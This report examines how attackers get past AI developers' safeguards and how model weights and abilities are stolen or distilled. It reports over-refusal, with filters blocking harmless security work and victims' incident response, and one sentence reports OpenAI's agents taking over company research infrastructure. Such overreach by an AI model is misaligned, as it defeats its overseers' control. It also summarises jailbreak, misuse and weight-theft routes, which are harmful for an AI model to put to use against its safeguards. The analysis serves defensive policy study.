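Anyone who wants to use a hosted AI model to attack a company, through their own account or a stolen one, has to get past the developer's safeguards. Those safeguards did not stop the criminals who used stolen keys in 2026. Over the year, Anthropic and OpenAI have come to rely less on judging each request and more on checking who sends it.

### What an attacker has to get past

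AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model usually can't verify a user's stated purpose, so a user who lies about it can often get help that the model would otherwise refuse.

Filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, are separate, smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model writes. According to Anthropic, when a classifier detects a hacking request to Fable, the public version of the Mythos model, it stops Fable from answering and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice of the switch.

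Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* distinguishes work that few people other than criminals do, such as writing ransomware, from work that defenders do too, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Claude's filters block both by default, but defenders can apply to have the second kind unblocked.

Account monitoring covers many requests at once, often after the model has answered them. A single question about the machines on a network proves little, but an account that asks about 40 unrelated companies' networks in a week looks suspicious. Anthropic keeps most customers' Fable and Mythos requests for 30 days to look for such patterns. Its *Usage Policy* allows it to warn users, slow their access, or suspend or close their accounts. The company doesn't treat a blocked request as proof of wrongdoing, since the filters also block harmless work.

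With vetted access, the maker relaxes some of the filters for approved users.

None of these safeguards is reliable alone, but they fail in different situations. An attacker who uses a stolen key hides their identity, but the filters still apply to their requests. If a request gets past the filters, the company may still close the account a week later when it reviews the account's history.

### The same request from an owner and a burglar

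Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A tester might ask a model to list the machines on a network, look for known vulnerabilities and find out how far one stolen password would get an intruder. An attacker needs the same help and can ask for it in the same words. The tester has the owner's permission, but the model can't check that from the request.

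Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from criminal hacking without knowing what the user intends. This is true of many requests, though some are plainly criminal and an account's history gives some context. For the ambiguous requests, a company has to decide whether its filters should let them through, which helps criminal hackers, or block them, which hinders legitimate security testers.

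Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as well as harmful ones. The company calls this a "safety margin". With it, someone who gets slightly past the filters will usually get only something harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Security researchers noticed the filters at once. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of offensive researchers at IBM, as saying that Fable refused even to read a blog post if it had some connection to security. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, found that asking the model to write secure code triggered the filters. Anthropic said the filters were triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average includes people who use Fable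 for unrelated tasks such as letters and spreadsheets, so the share must be much higher among people who work in security.

### One attacker and more than 1,000 sessions

A June 2026 study by the security research group OALABS shows how little trained refusals can do against someone who lies about the purpose of the work. OALABS received a copy of a hacker's working files from a hijacked server he used to launch attacks. The files recorded more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents and break-ins at 14 or more companies.

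The attacker was not an expert. His instructions were often vague, and Claude worked out which services to examine, wrote exploits, checked that they gave access and collected the data. He also had Claude edit his CV on the same server, which revealed his full name, education and LinkedIn profile. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he also confirmed his home internet address to the agent, and that the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

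In all those sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 flagged nine, according to Uren, but the attacker still got the work done each time.

VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that Claude did most of the work, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex played a small part in research and in reviewing reports. Claude therefore had many more chances to object, so the figures above do not show that Anthropic's model was nine times as strict.

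Both models also date from late 2025. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, had no filters that block hacking requests, so Opus 4.5 presumably had none either. The study is good evidence that refusals alone are weak, but it provides little evidence about the filters Anthropic has added since.

It is also unclear how much harm the attacker did. The logs contain no evidence that he managed to steal funds or sell the data.

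A broader study by Cisco's Talos group had similar findings. It examined prompt histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, from tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models, whose weights are private, and easily got past their safeguards.

Both studies probably make refusals look less effective than they are. A would-be hacker who gives up after several refusals never attacks anyone, and researchers are unlikely to see his logs. But the studies do show that a beginner can sometimes get past refusals and then continue for more than a thousand sessions.

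### How well Fable's filters have held

In early June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that the company had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos's hacking abilities. It called making them both strong and precise "a major challenge". On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and said the safeguards were now good enough for a public release. The safeguards were strong, but Anthropic acknowledged that they were not yet precise.

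Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. But these were single requests, and a real attacker can keep trying over a long conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use one on a large scale.

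The first public failure came within days, when researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

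Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, this failure of Fable's filters gave an attacker no new capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers can test the models it named.

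The company then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though that figure applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about. The new filter also blocked harmless programming work more often. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

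The dispute showed that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure.

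In early testing, the filters on Fable 5.2, which came out in November, blocked about 60 per cent fewer security requests than those on Fable 5.1, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust, which would mean they have become better at recognising harmless work. They still block penetration testing and exploit writing for all Fable users.

### Who can get the rest

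People who need to do that blocked work have to apply for access. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, it expanded the programme to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Under a separate Cyber Verification Program, vetted security workers faced fewer blocks on Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that a single programme with three tiers would replace this arrangement.

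OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how the company later added tiers and a model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
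| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Photo ID for individuals; business registration for organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Evidence of past security work; background checks on staff |
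| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol | For individuals, ID, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Review of the organisation and its planned work |

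Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what applicants need. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show an industry accreditation or public credit for a vulnerability it recently found. Without either, it needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and an example of recent work. A company that wants to test its own network must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A filter can't determine from a request whether a test is authorized. The company's confirmation provides that information, although Anthropic still has to trust its word about each test.

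Anthropic also makes access harder to steal. Organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and the two higher tiers don't allow API keys. From December 15, Defense Access will also stop accepting API keys and will require phishing-resistant login. Anthropic's systems enforce some of these rules by blocking access until the customer's settings comply. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has complied.

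No tier permits extortion, election interference, attacks that knock a service offline, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do, and it can withdraw access at any time. Security firms need separate approval to use the programme for client work.

OpenAI's checks on individuals are stricter in that each person must own a physical security key whose login data nobody can copy, so they can't share access just by sending someone a password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals also go through a government ID check. Organisations approved for Red need a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and can reach it only from internet addresses they have registered.

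Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how much access they give individuals. Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security work, but still blocks exploit writing. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for this tier within two days. OpenAI loosens refusals for individuals on GPT-6 Sol but keeps the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Vetting can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed the affected Blue users' access and told them to apply again.

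### The leak of Mythos Preview

Two earlier break-ins at other organisations helped outsiders get into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting programs to AI models. Another group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor, an AI-training start-up, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The data included clues to how Anthropic named and stored its models.

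A few people in a private Discord chat group used those clues to guess where Mythos Preview was online. They got in through a supplier's systems, using the login of the member who worked for an Anthropic contractor that evaluates the company's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the story public on April 21, about two weeks into the trial release. Bloomberg's source, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access. The claim that the group used the model only for harmless tasks, such as making websites, is weaker because it rests on the source's word. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased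 Anthropic models.

Anthropic said only that it was investigating the report and had no indication that the activity went beyond the supplier. It did not confirm that anyone had used the model.

The identity check failed, and monitoring apparently did too, since the group still had access when Bloomberg's story came out. But the group reportedly avoided hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If so, monitoring limited what they were willing to do, even though it didn't find them. A criminal who needed the model for only one day might have risked being noticed.

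### The argument over vetted access

Anthropic's main argument for vetting is that it gives defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before criminals get a model of similar ability. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Vetting should also reduce the number of attackers who get the strongest tools. A criminal can apply with a false identity, but that takes more work than opening an ordinary account and leaves a trail for investigators.

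Vetting also allows stricter filters for everyone else. If professional testers had no other way to do their work, Anthropic would be under much more pressure to allow ambiguous requests.

Critics reply that every partner gives intruders another way to reach the model. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thinks thousands of people at the first partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, which made a leak nearly inevitable. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him as saying that China must already have gained access. The only evidence he offered was that a chat group had done so.

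The April case supports Lindner's general point less directly than it seems to. The login came from a contractor that tested models for Anthropic, not from a company that received Mythos to defend itself. Anthropic would have needed testers even if it had given no defenders access to the model. A developer therefore has to apply the same controls to its suppliers as to its customers.

The current programme's limits on users, ban on long-lived keys and stronger logins address part of the objection by making it harder for a thief to use a copied credential. They do less to stop an approved employee from letting friends use a logged-in computer.

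Another approach is to give people the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a list of flaws, a suggested patch or an alert. A thief who gets into such a product can't simply ask it for an exploit. But a list of flaws in the owner's code would still be useful to an intruder, so the customer's account needs protection too.

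These products also address the complaint that vetting leaves out small defenders. When Anthropic released Fable in June, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said giving an ability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). He welcomed Fable because everyone could use it on their own systems, but its filters blocked much of that work.

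The complaint is somewhat weaker now, because individual researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects. But a small clinic or town council with no security staff is unlikely to apply, and will benefit only if its software and security suppliers use these models well.

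Some defenders can't get access, whatever their size. Daybreak isn't available in every region. According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they mean a hospital's chance of getting help may depend partly on its country.

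Refusals can also hurt the victims of an attack, as Hugging Face found in July when commercial models refused to help with much of its investigation. Helton describes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how Claude blocked his security research and Anthropic approved him for dual-use work only a few days after he registered. But a break-in like the one at Hugging Face can unfold in hours, so even a two-day wait is too long. Vetting therefore helps only victims who applied before the attack, and approved users still run into some blocks.

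Uren thinks the restrictions will eventually fail because open-weight models are catching up. Anthropic's case allows for the restrictions being temporary, but it depends on defenders using the head start to fix software flaws.

### No known attacks with Fable or Mythos

The best evidence for Anthropic's approach is its September 2026 report on misuse. In cyber cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The attackers all used weaker models, although they included determined groups and at least one tried hard to reach an unreleased Claude model. The restrictions therefore probably kept the strongest hacking abilities of Anthropic's models from most of the attackers it knows about.

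The finding covers only about two of the nine months for Fable, because the model was public for three days in June and then from July 1. Attackers who had already built their systems around Opus had little reason to switch so soon to a model that blocked hacking requests. Mythos was available for longer, but to few people.

Anthropic may also have missed some attacks. It apparently didn't notice the Discord group, and it might not notice a careful spy who used an approved company's account for work that looked like the company's own. The filters may also hide some attempts, because when they block a Fable user's request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. An attacker who started with Fable could therefore appear in the records as an Opus user.

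Anthropic's report includes one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos model, so at least one group that meant to break the rules got answers from it.

The absence of known attacks could mean that the filters stopped many attackers or that few tried. Outsiders could tell which if Anthropic published how many accounts had tried to use Fable for hacking, how far they had got and how many it had banned. The broader access that began in October will be a harder test, because many more people can now use Mythos with some of its filters relaxed.

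## Stolen weights and unauthorised copies of models

Filters, account monitoring and vetted access work only while a model stays on its maker's servers, so someone who copies the weights can run the model without them. A rival company can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by collecting millions of its answers and training its own model on them. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has publicly confirmed that intruders stole its weights, but US companies and agencies accuse several Chinese developers of copying American models by training on their answers.

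### What a stolen copy allows

A developer can cancel a stolen access key, but if someone steals the model's weights, the developer can't disable the copy, fix weaknesses in it or find out who is using it.

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its trained refusals by training it further until it complies, or by editing the weights directly, a method known as "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calling safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". The same applies to a stolen model, because the thief also has the weights.

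Stolen models can also spread beyond the first thief, who can't stop a buyer from selling more copies. A spy agency that steals a model can likewise lose it to another thief. RAND points out that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy of it has no value.

A stolen model loses value over time because its maker releases better ones and open-weight models catch up. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot said that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models but beat some of them at certain tasks. A thief might therefore have only a few months in which the stolen weights are much better than what anyone can download, though that could be enough time for an attacker who already has a list of targets.

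The thief also needs hardware. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. To run at a useful speed, the weights have to be held in the processors' fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of it, so the thief needs 13 H100s to hold the weights, plus some memory for the users' conversations. Many universities and companies own that much equipment, and a thief with somebody else's cloud account might not have to pay for it. Running hundreds of agents at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face, would take far more hardware.

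The software that runs the model has to match its architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is much less information, more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorise it. Free programs already run large open-weight models across many processors, but somebody would have to adapt these programs to a private model with an unusual design. That could be a serious obstacle for a criminal gang, but a state or a rival AI company already employs engineers who do this kind of work.

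### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways attackers could access a model's weights, grouped into nine categories.

| Category | Ways | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting n-days and zero-days |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed keys |
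| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or backdoors in the system that decides who gets in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes, less protected copies of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment, reaching machines with no network connection |
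| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacks through suppliers of software, equipment or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly to steal things other than model weights. Some cost very little, such as RAND's example of a $180 USB cable that lets someone control a device remotely. A company that fully protects itself against one category of attack may still be open to the others.

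To estimate who could use each method, RAND defined five classes of attacker.

| Class | Comparable to | Budget for the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amateurs | One capable person working for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts working for several months | Up to $1 million |
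| Leading state hacking agencies, standard operations | 100 specialists working for a year | Up to $10 million |
| The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists working for years | Up to $1 billion |

The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for at least one of the two state classes. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and the less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about spying, physical break-ins and what the strongest states can do, but agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

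RAND thinks its scores may be too low, since states keep their best methods secret. The scores are also more than two years old. The experts disagreed more about who could get zero-days in large numbers than about most other points. AI has since made zero-days easier to find, and the Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduate members produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A well-organised criminal group can probably now do some of what only a state could do in 2024.

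### How long the copying takes

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. The time this takes is

t = 8Nb / r

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes that store each one, r is the speed of the connection in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. For the trillion-parameter model above, with one byte per parameter, the thief has to move 8 trillion bits.

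| Speed of the connection | Time to copy the model |
| --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

At the highest transfer speed, a thief could copy the weights during one night shift. At the lowest, copying would take years, giving the developer time to notice and leaving the thief with a badly outdated model. A developer can therefore make theft over the network nearly pointless, even if the intruder is already inside, by strictly limiting the traffic that leaves the machines holding its weights.

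A model's size gives little protection against theft without such a limit. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. The whole model in the example is no larger than that.

The rate limit has to apply to all outgoing connections combined. Ten connections at 100 kilobits per second each would cut the time to copy the model from 2.5 years to three months. The thief can also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely. Using half a byte per parameter instead of one halves the time but makes the model somewhat worse.

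A developer can't set the limit as low as it likes, because the model has to send out its answers. Suppose one server produces 5,000 words a second for all its users, at about six bytes a word. That comes to 240 kilobits per second, which is more than the slowest connection in the table. A thief who replaced every answer from that server with pieces of the weights would still need more than a year to copy them all, and customers would complain long before then. A company with thousands of servers has to make sure that no intruder can use many of them at once.

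None of this helps against an employee who walks out with a drive. A terabyte fits in a pocket.

### The record of leaks and thefts

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would take 17 minutes to copy at 1 gigabit per second. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed another leak, which he blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. Citing these two cases, RAND counts at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

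In both leaks, the developers had given the files to outsiders and one of the recipients passed them on, so no break-in was involved. Anthropic and OpenAI don't hand out the weights of their best models, so their customers can't leak them in this way.

In 2026, criminals stole models from organisations outside the small group of frontier developers. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two cases from a September report by Google. Attackers took drug research and a private AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them unless it paid. Others took source code, prompts, scripts for running models and credentials from a company that generates media with AI, and also demanded money. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* adds that UNC6508, the China-linked group that Google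 suspects of running models inside its victims' clouds, sought AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

These thieves apparently wanted ransom or research. Neither account mentions anyone using a stolen model for further attacks, and a model trained to find drugs would be of little use for hacking. The cases are relevant mainly because they show that criminals now consider models worth stealing, whereas until recently they usually targeted customer records.

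Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state-backed hackers and influence groups it tracks. A Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model in 2026 but failed. But OpenAI's own agents took over part of the company's research infrastructure in July, so a frontier developer's internal systems can be compromised.

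The lack of a confirmed theft is decent evidence that criminals haven't managed one. They would probably have tried to sell the weights or demanded a ransom, and someone would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that states haven't, because they would want to keep a theft secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

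### Know-how that leaks in a conversation

A thief can also take the knowledge of how to build a model. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, applies the method of the 2024 study to "algorithmic insights", which are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems substantially better, such as a more efficient way to train a model. It lists 44 ways of stealing them, again in nine categories.

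Insights are harder to guard than weights because there is no single file to protect. The same idea may be in the code, a chat message, experimental results and the heads of everyone who worked on it. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, or can be read off a screen. Limits on outgoing traffic do not protect insights, because a page of notes takes about a quarter of a second to send at 100 kilobits per second, while the model in the example would take 2.5 years at that speed.

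Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, where employees know only the parts of the research they need for their own work. This limits what any one spy or careless colleague can give away. It also hinders research, since people often get ideas from hearing about each other's projects. They think a developer could need isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work to defend against the most capable states. Some of these measures would require government help and years of preparation.

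Someone who steals a technique for building AI models still has to train a model with it, which requires far more computing power than running a stolen model. Stolen techniques are therefore less useful to criminals than to a rival developer or a state that already has the processors. Unlike stolen weights alone, a technique can improve every model that the thief trains afterwards.

### How distillation copies a model

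Distillation lets an outsider imitate a model without access to its weights or the research behind it. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the method in 2015. In their version, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible answer. For example, a teacher completing "The capital of France is" might give "Paris" a probability of 98 per cent and divide the rest among other cities. Those small probabilities also give the student information about how the teacher relates the possible answers.

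An outsider normally sees only the words that the teacher model outputs, so the copying company needs many more examples. It sends the teacher a large set of tasks, throws out the bad answers, and trains its own model to give a high probability to each word in the good ones.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because the student learns much more from a worked solution to a maths problem than from the answer alone. Google and Anthropic therefore give users only summaries of what their models write while reasoning. Several of the companies that Anthropic accuses found ways to get the full text anyway, and one tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would work.

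Developers can also use the teacher model for work their staff would otherwise do. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, had Claude grade other models' answers, clean up training data and write practice tasks. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training systems. These uses speed up model development, as distillation does, though they are not distillation in the strict sense.

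### Fake accounts and rerouted customers

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers get access through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of fraudulent accounts and use stolen API keys. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Resellers of this sort also supply criminals with cheap access.

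Some developers could use other people's conversations with models instead of asking the questions themselves. Middlemen save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on conversations it had bought. Anthropic thinks that another developer, MiniMax, set up a reseller through a shell company to collect conversations with American models. It thinks so partly because the service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

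Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. It says that over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought Moonshot's Kimi had answered. Moonshot saved at least some of the conversations and used them to train its models.

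An American company received customers' secrets along with their requests. These included surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras, which a user probably connected to the Chinese military had uploaded. They also included working credentials for a Russian government database, contained in requests that DeepSeek passed on.

Anthropic published counts of exchanges (a request and its answer) for five of the seven developers it accused in September 2026. The daily averages below follow from its totals.

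| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

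The totals cover periods of different lengths, so comparing them can be misleading. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily traffic was more than three times as high.

The number of exchanges Anthropic alleges has grown quickly. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* gives the earlier figures. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of a combined 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba of 28.8 million between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. Alibaba's later daily average was two and a half times that. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, since Anthropic can count only the traffic it recognises.

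Google's figures have risen even more, but they don't measure growth, because the earlier one comes from a single example and the later one from the largest cases. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. By September, Google was regularly seeing coordinated campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts, Mitchell reports. Google also said in February that the companies and researchers behind such attempts came from all over the world, so the practice isn't limited to China.

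### How much ability passes over

Anthropic says distillation produced large gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these developers collected. It also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, presumably because better reasoning helps with almost everything. Its report gives no numbers for these results, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the gains were.

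*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. It names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. It calls DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

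Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the original R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The mismatch may be careless drafting, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

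The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been public for less than four weeks in all by July 23, when US officials were already accusing Moonshot over K3. A developer can add distilled data late in training, so the claim could be true. But Anthropic's report says most of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, and its account of Moonshot doesn't mention Fable.

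Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that AI researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claims about K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Both sides could be partly right, since a developer can invent new methods and also train on answers from another company's model. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Only the developers of K3 and Alibaba's Qwen could do that with their models.

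Distillation has probably helped these companies substantially. They probably wouldn't spend so much effort and money on a method that didn't work, and developers use it on their own models because it works. It is unknown how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models.

The maker's filters and monitoring don't carry over to a distilled model, but refusals may. The distilled model can learn to refuse from training examples in which the original model refuses. The developer training it can remove those examples beforehand or add other refusals, so whether a distilled model has safeguards depends on that developer.

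Distillation therefore matters most for misuse when the student model's weights are public, as Kimi K3's are. Anyone can then download the model, with the abilities it copied, and remove its refusals without breaking into any system. Public weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used one of Zhipu's open-weight models to investigate the July break-in.

Strong filters on the teacher model appear to protect at least its hacking abilities from distillation. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking exercises. Anthropic says that its safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then turned to another American company's leading model, and to the older Opus 4.6 mainly for grading, because it considered their safeguards weaker. If so, the filters protected Fable but didn't keep Zhipu from getting similar material from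 other models. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted users can access.

Developers have other defences. Anthropic uses filters trained to recognise mass copying, and it can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. Google can alter its model's behaviour so that a model trained on its answers learns less. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. However, a company might suspect the wrong customer, who would then get worse answers without knowing it. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that AI companies detect and prevent misuse with "mixed success", and that they have to weigh prevention against keeping their products easy to use.

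### What the accused companies say

The companies have said very little. When Anthropic published its September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not answered questions about the June accusation from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

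The Chinese government has responded on behalf of those accused. In an April memo, the White House accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. The Commerce Ministry later said there was "no factual or legal basis" for such accusations.

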